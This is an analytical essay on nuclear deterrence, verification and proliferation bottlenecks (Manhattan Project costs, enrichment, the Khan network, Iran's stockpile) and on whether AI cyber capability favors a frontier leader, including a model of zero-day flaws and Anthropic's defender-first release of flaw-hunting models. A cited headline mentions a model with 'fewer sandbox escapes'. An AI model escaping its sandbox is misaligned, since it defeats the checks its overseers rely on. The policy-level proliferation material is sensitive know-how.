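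A state can deter an attack without publishing the size of its arsenal. The United States did not officially reveal the current size of its own until 2010, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A small state has more reason for secrecy, because an attacker who knows the state has exactly 20 missiles knows when he has found them all. China has never published its total, but in September 2025 it paraded land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear missiles through Beijing.

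Verification has become harder since New START expired. In a speech attacking the treaty, an American under secretary of state still granted that its inspections and data exchanges had provided some verification (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). Russia's foreign minister said that month that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Satellites can still count silos and submarines, but they can't show how many warheads are on a missile, which inspectors used to check.

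### Knowing whom to punish

A long-range missile is hard to launch anonymously. Infrared satellites detect the heat of its exhaust, radars track the missile, and computers trace its path back to the launch site. A missile fired from a submarine can be traced only to a patch of ocean, but few countries have submarines that can fire one. An invader is even easier to identify, because a government that wants territory has to send soldiers to hold it.

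Radar can't track a bomb hidden in a shipping container. Investigators would depend on nuclear forensics, which grew out of the chemistry that revealed the Soviet test. Debris can show whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium, how its makers produced the material, and something about the design. To name a country, however, investigators need samples or records from it for comparison. In 2005 American officials concluded that uranium Libya had surrendered probably came from North Korea, but they did so largely by ruling out other suppliers, because they had no North Korean sample.

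The analysis could take days or weeks, and at best it shows who made the material, which might have been stolen. Intelligence and police work could fill some of the gaps, and with nine nuclear-armed states the list of suspects is short. But identifying a supplier doesn't guarantee punishment. In April 2008 American officials announced that North Korea had helped Syria build the reactor that Israel had bombed the year before. Six months later the United States took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, as part of a deal over North Korea's own nuclear program. Supplying a bomb that went off in a city would surely bring a harsher response, but there is no precedent for how strong the evidence would have to be.

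### Weapons that revelation would ruin

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the country is attacked, but an attack comes before it has told anyone about the machine. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the film to introduce a real problem. A new tank or missile still works after the enemy learns about it, but what they call a clandestine capability may not, because the enemy can fix the weakness it exploits. Its owner can keep it hidden, in which case it deters nobody, or demonstrate it and risk making it useless. If the owner only claims to have it, the enemy probably won't believe the claim.

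They advise a government to consider how easily it could replace the capability and how easily the enemy could counter it. Their American examples from the Cold War show that the answers can vary widely.

| Capability | What the United States did | Reason or result |
|---|---|---|
| Following Soviet missile submarines | Kept it secret | After a spy ring exposed it, recovering even part of it took years |
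| Canopy Wing, an alleged program to disrupt Soviet military command | Kept it secret | The Soviets could probably have fixed the flaws fairly easily |
| Listening to Soviet air defense radio | Revealed it in 1983, to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner | The method was not unique, and changing procedures would have been slow and costly |
| Stealth aircraft | Let the Soviets learn that they worked, and apparently fed them false details about how | The CIA knew of no Soviet countermeasure in 1988 |

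Truman's 1949 announcement fits this advice. It revealed that the United States could detect tests, but the Soviet Union could not stop dust from an above-ground explosion from drifting abroad. The White House still protected its detection methods, refusing on security grounds to give details when it announced another Soviet test in October 1951 (Truman Library, 1951).

The stealth case also shows that a government can sometimes reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, thought this made the choice between revealing and concealing a weapon less stark than Green and Long suggested. Holmes added that a weapon kept completely secret may fail in battle because its crews never practice with it under realistic conditions.

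The distinction helps the weaker side in a crisis. A state can show off the missiles it would use to retaliate, because knowing they exist does little to help an enemy stop them. A rival that has secretly learned to follow submarines or block launch orders cannot prove it without inviting countermeasures, so it will have trouble using the advantage as a threat. The same would be true of an AI system that was unusually good at either task. The danger is that the weaker state may not know it has become vulnerable, and may stand firm in a crisis when it would otherwise have backed down.

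### Hidden and imaginary arsenals

A deterrent can be known without being declared, as Israel's is. Israel has never admitted having nuclear weapons and has no confirmed test, though an American satellite recorded a suspicious flash over the southern ocean in 1979. But the CIA concluded in 1974 that Israel had produced nuclear weapons, and in 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, gave photographs from inside its nuclear plant to a British newspaper. Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel in 1991 but put no chemical warheads on them, possibly because it feared an Israeli nuclear reply, though it also had to fear the United States. Israel's silence gives its neighbors and its American ally less reason to respond, and does little to weaken the deterrent because everyone already believes Israel has the weapons.

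South Africa's weapons were much better hidden, and there is little sign that they deterred anyone. The country built six bombs in the late 1970s and the 1980s, dismantled them, and told the world only in 1993. The bombs used the same simple method as the Hiroshima bomb, so they did not need a full test. The government's plan relied on others eventually knowing about the weapons. It would say nothing unless the country was in serious danger, then tell Western governments privately, and finally announce the weapons or test one if those governments still did not help. Cuban and Angolan troops fought South African forces in Angola until 1988, apparently without regard to a bomb that South Africa had not acknowledged.

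Khrushchev claimed to have more missiles than the Soviet Union had. Many Americans believed him, and the bluff may have made Washington more cautious for a few years. But it did not get Western troops out of Berlin, and it helped build support for a large American missile program, which went ahead even after satellites had exposed the bluff. Khrushchev's threats were never entirely empty, because Soviet bombers and shorter-range missiles could reach Western Europe. A state with no weapons would have been in far more trouble if satellites had exposed its bluff.

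### Testing and monitoring in 2026

Testing has become a less common way to prove that a weapon works. Countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, but only North Korea is known to have done so since 1998, most recently in 2017. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has 188 signatures. It has not entered into force because nine states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

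The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway, with 307 of its planned 337 facilities certified by February. It can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield, and it detected all six North Korean tests, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026).

Smaller explosions are now in dispute. In his February speech, DiNanno accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for tests of hundreds of tons. China denied it. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) recounts that Robert Floyd, who heads the organization that runs the network, at first said the organization had detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test. Eleven days later, Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded two tiny tremors 12 seconds apart, far too small for anyone to determine the cause from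 those data alone. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the moratorium on explosive nuclear weapons tests* places them more than 100 kilometers from the northern edge of China's old test site.

DiNanno said China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 study that found this could make an explosion in rock look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 300-ton test would resemble one of about 8 to 15 tons. Seismologists may be able to detect even that at a known test site, where they can compare it with recordings of earlier explosions. But a Norwegian seismology foundation could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

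Small secret tests could help engineers check a weapon's safety or improve its design, but they impress a rival only if the rival finds out. A government that muffles its tests therefore probably wants better weapons rather than a stronger signal. Open testing may return. President Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, although it has not conducted a nuclear explosion since 1992.

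Efforts to improve monitoring continue. In September the NNSA, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to study how to detect muffled tests (NNSA, 2026). In November about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). Real inspections cannot take place until the treaty enters into force.

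China has also raised the idea of exchanging visits to nuclear laboratories with the United States, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The Chinese, Russian and American presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but their statement, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention testing. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

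### Which doubts a deterrent can survive

Knowing whom to punish is essential to deterrence, because doubt about it can rule out retaliation altogether. An attacker who is 60 percent sure of destroying every enemy weapon still faces a 40 percent chance of retaliation, ten times what was needed in the example of the large state and its neighbor. But a victim who is only 60 percent sure who attacked it may not retaliate at all, because it would run a 40 percent risk of killing millions of people in the wrong country. In most wars the attacker's identity is clear. It is in real doubt mainly when a bomb is smuggled in, and even then a sponsor could not safely assume that a government that had just lost a city would wait for proof.

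A rival also needs some reason to believe that the weapons exist and that a few might survive an attack, but this belief can rest on leaks, satellite pictures or a country's reputation for competent engineering. Tests, published numbers and inspections aren't necessary, though they make bluffing harder and a fatal miscalculation less likely. This matters most to a state whose arsenal is so small that an enemy might doubt it.

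## Why only states obtained the bomb

No terrorist group, rebel army or company has ever had a nuclear weapon. The bomb has equalized power only among states, and only nine of them have it. It has also spread more slowly than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he warned that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

The hardest part of building a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every such weapon needs. After 1945 many people believed instead that the bomb depended on a secret that a spy could carry on a few sheets of paper. If they had been right, a few determined physicists could have built one almost anywhere.

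### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the United States had spent $1.9 billion on its bomb project by the end of 1945. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the main plants enriched uranium, received 63 percent of that, and the plutonium works at Hanford received 21 percent. Los Alamos, the laboratory where Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs, cost $74 million, or 4 percent. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people, most of them building or running the plants.

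Nobody knew which way of making fissile material would work in time, so the government paid for several at once, which raised the cost. The two largest plants at Oak Ridge each cost more than six times as much as Los Alamos. A later country could have saved money by choosing just one method, but even Hanford alone cost five times as much as Los Alamos.

Later countries knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and several had spies or foreign help. Yet Gordin points out that none has built one faster than the Manhattan Project, which took about three and a half years.

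### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory began testing whether a country with limited resources could design a bomb without secret information. It assigned the design to physicists who had just finished their doctorates. They had little or no experience with nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). They could use only unclassified publications, and they communicated with the experts overseeing them in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint.

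The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has declassified about the project. The project's rules called for a weapon that, in small numbers, would "give a small nation a significant effect on their foreign relations," which is close to what Gallois expected of a small arsenal. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, the physicists had a detailed design. A weapons expert told them that a bomb built from it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

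The experiment doesn't show that anybody could have designed a bomb. The physicists had Livermore's computers for their calculations, and the laboratory ranked them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. James Frank, a weapons designer who introduced their briefings, doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. They also produced only a paper design, and building a device takes practical skills that are hard to learn from documents.

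They also did not have to obtain any fissile material. Plutonium production was the major expense in a cost estimate in their report, at $60 million for the plants (roughly $600 million in today's money) and about $10 million a year to run them. Real programs have often cost much more. Iraq spent billions of dollars in the 1980s and employed thousands of people without making enough material for one bomb.

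### What it takes to make the material

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A reactor makes it from uranium, and a chemical plant then has to separate it from the highly radioactive used fuel.

| | Enriched uranium | Plutonium |
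|---|---|---|
| Plant | Usually thousands of centrifuges, with other plants to prepare the uranium | A reactor and a heavily shielded chemical plant |
| Time | Years to build, then months or more to make a first bomb's worth | Years to build, then months or more to make a first bomb's worth |
| What outsiders may detect | Construction and purchases of specialized equipment | Construction, the reactor's heat and radioactive gases from the chemical plant |
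| Inspectors' threshold | 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 8 kilograms |

The thresholds come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear programs. The IAEA calls each one a "significant quantity," the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out that a country could make a bomb. It uses these quantities for accounting, and they are not the physical minimums needed for a bomb.

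Analysts measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Published estimates suggest that enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units. Enriching a year's fuel for a large power reactor takes more than 100,000. A plant that can fuel one reactor could therefore make material for about twenty bombs a year, so a country can come close to a weapon through a legal program that looks civilian.

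Enrichment plants have also become easier to hide. One enrichment building at Oak Ridge was half a mile long and used enormous amounts of electricity. A centrifuge plant can fit underground and needs far less power. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, not inspectors, exposed two hidden nuclear sites in Iran, including the enrichment plant at Natanz.

### Four ways to use the bottleneck

A bomb program needs large plants, special equipment and several years, which gives other governments a chance to find it and interfere. They have used inspections, export controls, sabotage and bombing. Some people hope computing chips could be a similar bottleneck for advanced AI.

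Under IAEA inspections, called safeguards, a country declares its nuclear material and plants, and inspectors check that nothing is missing. They should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month. But they can miss anything a country doesn't declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret program, partly at a site they had been visiting. The IAEA then drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places. Countries can decline to sign it, and Iran stopped applying it in February 2021.

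In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on what they would sell and under what conditions. Export controls like these slow a program and raise its cost, and a suspicious order can reveal the program. They work less well when a country can make the equipment itself or buy it through front companies.

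The best-known act of sabotage was Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced the machines fairly quickly and later installed many more.

Bombing has a mixed record too. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Saddam Hussein then put far more people and money into a secret enrichment program. That program ended only after a war over Kuwait and years of intrusive inspections. Syria apparently did not try again after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007, and within four years it was in a civil war.

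### The Khan network and North Korea

The biggest leak in the system began in the Netherlands. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a company that helped develop centrifuges for a European enrichment consortium. He took designs and a list of suppliers back to Pakistan, which used them to build its own enrichment plant.

From the late 1980s Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using workshops and middlemen in several countries. In October 2003 American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya. Libya gave up its program that December. Khan confessed on television two months later, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

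Libya ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges from Khan's network, which also gave it a weapon design, but it never ran a working enrichment plant. It had money but lacked the engineers and industry to build a plant from the parts. Iran and North Korea had the engineers and industry, and the network probably saved them years. Khan's sales therefore made enrichment much easier for states that already had some industry, but did little for those that had none.

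North Korea first pursued the bomb with plutonium. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Safeguards had given warning, but no government was willing to accept the consequences of stopping the program by force. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant that outsiders had not publicly identified, with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. If one of the world's poorer countries can make both plutonium and enriched uranium while under sanctions, poverty alone doesn't keep a state from getting the bomb.

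### Groups that tried

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that expected the end of the world, had hundreds of millions of dollars in assets and recruited trained scientists. It looked for nuclear weapons in Russia and in 1993 bought a sheep ranch in Western Australia, where it explored for uranium. It got neither a bomb nor the material for one. It did make sarin, a nerve agent, and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

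Aum made a chemical weapon but not a nuclear one, though it had the same money and wish to kill on a large scale in both cases. This is good evidence that fissile material was the obstacle. The comparison isn't perfect, because Aum put much more effort into chemical and biological weapons, but it probably did so partly because they were easier to make.

Al-Qaeda also tried to get a bomb. In the early 1990s its members tried to buy uranium in Sudan, but the sellers seem to have been swindlers. Osama bin Laden later consulted Pakistani nuclear scientists, with no known result.

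A group hiding from the police could hardly build and run an enrichment plant, so it would realistically have to steal or buy material that a state has made. Robert Selden, one of the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment, thought a terrorist group could build a weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. The world has more than 1,200 tons of highly enriched uranium, enough for tens of thousands of weapons. Known seizures from smugglers have been far smaller than a significant quantity, and the largest was about three kilograms. Private groups have therefore failed partly because states guard their material, and a large theft could give a group what it needs without an enrichment plant.

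### Iran

Iran got much further than any of these groups. It insisted that its program was peaceful, although the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organized weapons program until 2003. In 2015 it agreed to cut its stock of enriched uranium by 98 percent and its operating centrifuges by two-thirds in exchange for relief from sanctions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

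President Trump left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the next year. By June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. Most of the work of enrichment comes early, so this uranium needed little more to reach weapons grade. At 60 percent, the stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

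Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. They argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon, while the IAEA said it had no credible sign of a coordinated weapons program (Murphy 2026, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). Both claims could be true, because a country can come close to a bomb without having decided to build one.

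The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. It also destroyed Iran's facilities for turning uranium into metal, according to CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran’s Nuclear Program*. American officials said the bombing set the program back about two years, but a leaked American intelligence assessment and the IAEA both put the delay at a few months.

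Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the program. Bombing the plants made it much harder for Iran to produce more enriched uranium. It had less effect on the uranium Iran already had, which weighed under half a ton and was far easier to move or bury than the plants. ThePrint reported in February 2026 that the IAEA and Western governments believed most of this uranium had survived, much of it in tunnels at Isfahan.

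The attacks also ended most inspections. Before them, the IAEA had access to every enrichment plant it knew to be operating and had verified all but 8 kilograms of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent. A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gave no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, because the agency had none it could give. Satellite pictures had shown regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, but not what the vehicles carried.

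The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump said one aim was to ensure that Iran never got a nuclear weapon, but he offered no evidence that it was working on one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*. A ceasefire in April and an interim deal in June stopped most of the fighting, but both sides have since traded strikes.

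Iran has meanwhile made its uranium harder to reach. In June it was collapsing tunnels and laying mines at the access points, according to American intelligence sources cited in *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026). This would slow an American raid, but it would also slow Iran if it wanted the material for a bomb. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found that construction at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground nuclear site, was busier in 2026 than ever before. The Pentagon has been testing munitions that may reach deeper than the bombs it used in 2025, according to *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (Al-Monitor, 2026).

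On 12 June 2025, Iran told inspectors about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. They planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while Trump is threatening its nuclear sites, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad. In early December Vice President JD Vance was still looking for a way to resume negotiations.

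### Before and after the first bomb

Governments have treated hostile states very differently depending on whether those states already had nuclear weapons.

| State | How far it got | What other governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | No bomb | Israel bombed a reactor in 1981; an American-led coalition bombed nuclear sites in 1991; the United States invaded in 2003 |
| Syria | A reactor near completion | Israel bombed it in 2007 |
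| Libya | Unassembled centrifuges | Improved relations after it disarmed in 2003, then bombed its forces during the 2011 uprising |
| Iran | 60 percent enriched uranium | Israel and the United States bombed it in 2025 and again from February 2026 |
| India | Tested in 1974 and 1998 | Imposed sanctions; the United States agreed to civilian nuclear trade in 2008 |
| Pakistan | Tested in 1998 | Imposed sanctions, and the United States lifted many of them in 2001 |
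| North Korea | Tested in 2006 | Imposed heavy sanctions and held summits |

Nobody has bombed the nuclear plants of India, Pakistan or North Korea since those states tested weapons. India and Pakistan have also exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. This pattern fits the view that the bomb equalizes power. A state without a bomb can threaten much less retaliation, and a state that is visibly close to getting one gives its enemies a reason to attack while they still can.

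But the two groups of states differ in other ways. Pakistan was a useful American partner in the 1980s and again after September 2001, and North Korea could already shell Seoul. Nuclear programs were not the only reason for the wars, either. NATO bombed Libya during a civil war, and the United States invaded Iraq long after Iraq's nuclear program had ended. Many countries that gave up nuclear work, such as Sweden and Brazil, were never attacked. The evidence is strongest for the narrower claim that the years just before a first bomb are dangerous for a state with powerful enemies. That danger gives such a state a reason to hurry or hide its program, but also a reason not to start one.

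### Did most countries want one?

A lack of fissile material cannot explain why so many rich countries have no bomb. Japan has an enrichment plant and keeps more than eight tons of separated plutonium at home, about a thousand of what the IAEA calls "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb. Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil also enrich uranium. About thirty countries have explored nuclear weapons, but only ten have built them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own.

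American protection gave Japan and West Germany less need for a bomb. Most other countries have no enemy they would need one to deter. Norms probably mattered too, though it is hard to say how much. Sweden worked on a weapon for years but dropped the idea in the 1960s. By then public opposition had grown, the cost had become clearer and leaders had come to expect Western help in a war, and any of these might have been reason enough to stop.

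The bottleneck still helped in such cases because it left time for diplomacy. In 1988 a Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States with evidence of secret weapons work, and Washington made Taiwan shut down the reactor involved. If Taiwan could have built a bomb in a few weeks, that pressure would have come too late.

By 2025 Iran had done most of the work of enrichment, so whether it built a bomb depended more on its leaders' decisions than on its access to material. For states, then, the difficulty of making fissile material mostly caused delay, and alliances, threats and lack of interest explain much of why more of them did not build bombs. Those explanations hardly apply to a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which could not be offered an alliance and did not care about treaties. If fissile material had been as easy to make as sarin, Aum might well have had a bomb.

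## Whether AI offense would favor the leader

Nuclear weapons made attack far easier than defense, but who gained from them also depended on other conditions. Small states with the bomb could deter large ones because a few warheads could do enough damage, some warheads could survive a first strike, and rivals knew the weapons existed. If AI also makes attack easier than defense, its effect on power will depend on whether similar conditions hold and on who can get the technology.

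### Domination, diffusion or neither

Some writers expect the frontier leader, the state or company with the most capable AI, to dominate everyone else. They argue that once a leader has AI that can do AI research, its systems may improve faster than a rival's, so a small lead keeps growing. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that whoever leads on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will have a decisive military advantage.

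*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his more specific claims that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive and that the advantage would hold "even against nuclear deterrents." It also quotes *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025), which warns that a state with a "strategic monopoly" on AI could remake world affairs as it liked.

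Aschenbrenner hoped the United States would use its lead to bargain. Once it was clearly winning, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept limits on building its own superintelligence. The Baruch plan also left the United States ahead until others had accepted controls. Stalin refused it, but he had a good chance of catching up, and a rival without that chance might have to accept.

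In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning one large enough to dominate all rivals without facing prohibitive retaliation. According to a reader's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), Bostrom thought the United States had such a lead in nuclear weapons at the end of the Second World War but found the drawbacks of using it too great.

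This is doubtful, since American planners of those years expected a long war even if they bombed 70 Soviet cities. In an online discussion of the chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), one reader similarly objected that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog post by pimpale, proposes a stricter test. A state has a decisive advantage only if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues developing its own. The United States would have failed that test in 1949, because it knew too little about Soviet nuclear plants to bomb them and Truman did not want to start a war.

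Other writers expect AI to help weaker actors do unacceptable harm. A group that could never enrich uranium might use AI to design a pathogen or shut down a power grid. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, asks whether advanced AI would change the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities. If it mainly spreads them, even a leader that is far ahead could have to avoid provoking weaker actors. A weaker state might also keep the nuclear weapons it already has. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the difficulty of disabling all of them as one reason to doubt that a leader could dominate.

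Another objection is that AI is not one weapon, so the comparison with the bomb fails. An OpenAI paper on international security treats AI as a broad capability that speeds up science, improves planning and helps governments understand events. A country could gain a great deal from these benefits without attacking anyone. Amadori and colleagues describe experts who expect AI to replace much human work but not to produce military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others.

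### Comparing the conditions

A single score for AI's offense-defense balance would hide much of this. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the term can refer to spending, damage, coercion or difficulty, and questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favors overall. The technologies are easier to compare on the separate conditions that mattered in the nuclear case.

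| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Cyberattack using AI | AI as a general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Enough" exists | Yes, a few warheads may do | Doubtful, since victims can often repair the damage | No known ceiling |
| The weaker side's means survive attack | Yes, if it hides them well | Often not, since a software update can disable them | Copies of a model survive, but data centers may not |
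| Rivals can see the capability | Mostly | Not without learning how to stop it | Partly, through published models and visible data centers |
| Victims can trace an attack | Yes, for missiles | Slowly, and with some doubt | Depends on the weapon |
| A bottleneck limits holders | Fissile material | Access to a capable model | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| A lead in attack also protects | Only by disarming the rival | Yes, if defenders fix the flaws they find | Differs from one use to another |

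Waltz's contrast between battleships and missiles helps explain why no level of AI capability may be "enough." An AI system attacking a network has to beat the one defending it, as one battleship had to beat another, so relative strength matters. A pathogen designed with AI is more like a missile, because it only has to reach people. AI might therefore help the leader in hacking but weak groups in biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that some fields may have a performance ceiling. As others approach it, the leader can no longer count on a better model, and the outcome depends on whether the capability favors attack.

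A cyber arsenal is harder to preserve than a nuclear one. A missile on a submarine still works after a rival improves its defenses, but a hacking method that depends on one software flaw stops working when someone repairs the flaw, perhaps without knowing that anybody planned to use it. A leader very good at finding flaws could therefore disarm a weaker state without attacking it, by repairing the flaws that state planned to use. But the weaker state can easily hide copies of its AI model, which is a large file, and use them to look for new flaws.

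Rivals also have trouble judging what a state's AI can do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. Inspectors could, for example, tell two similar-looking Soviet missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, but nobody has a comparable instrument for an AI system.

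Demonstrating a hacking method could also ruin it, as with the secret Cold War capabilities that Green and Long studied. According to pimpale, an actor can benefit from a covert capability only by using it, so covert capabilities tend to do more harm than those that can be used as open threats.

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of them, which limits how many companies can do it. But a trained model, unlike uranium, can be copied, so a thief who gets the file can skip training, the hardest step. Delaney notes that a follower might steal models and never fall far behind. It would still have fewer chips, however, so it could run fewer copies than the leader.

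### When attack and defense improve together

A state with ten times as many warheads as its rival is no better at stopping the rival's missiles. A lead in AI might protect a state better, because the same system can find flaws to exploit in attack or fix in defense.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that the balance between attack and defense can change as both sides invest more. They used a simple model of "zero days," software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and fixes *D*, each at random. The attacker can then expect to have

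*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

zero days. If there are 100 flaws and both sides are equally good at finding them, the result is as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero days the attacker has |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools help the attacker at first, when the two sides mostly find different flaws, and help the defender later, once the defender has found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its line and a large one can cover the whole front. They also found that the defender benefits if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

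The pattern holds only if the defender can cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that missile defense could do this even with a nearly unlimited supply of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Without full coverage, some missiles get through whenever interceptors miss. Suppose an attacker fires 10 missiles and the defender fires two interceptors at each, with each interceptor having a 70 percent chance of hitting. On average, 0.9 missiles get through. If both sides double their forces, 1.8 get through, so more investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

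The software model also illustrates the advantage of a lead. Suppose two states use the same software with 100 flaws. The leader finds 90 and fixes them in its own systems, while the weaker state finds and fixes 30. The leader then has 63 ways into the weaker state's systems, and the weaker state has three into the leader's. The leader is better at both attack and defense, an advantage no nuclear power has had over a rival with a second-strike force. But if one successful attack could do unacceptable harm, three openings might be enough to deter the leader.

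The leader's safety also depends on fixing the flaws it finds. If it finds 90 but fixes only 30, the weaker state has 21 openings instead of three.

Other uses of AI may not give the defender such help. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives the example of AI that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

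### What happened when defenders went first

In 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, gave defenders a head start by withholding a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. In early April it instead gave about 50 organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could look for flaws in their own software. By June they had found more than 10,000, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). Models in the same family also helped find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, some up to 20 years old.

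The head start was short. Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026) reported that Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, about two months after announcing that it would withhold Mythos Preview. A company can still block hacking requests on a public model and give trusted defenders fuller access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes Anthropic's efforts to extend that access for a later model. Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reported that by November Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2, which was even better at finding flaws.

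Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's total with its public ledger of flaws in September.

| Stage | Number | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Findings Anthropic reported | 26,153 | 100% |
| Entered in the public ledger | 2,736 | 10.5% |
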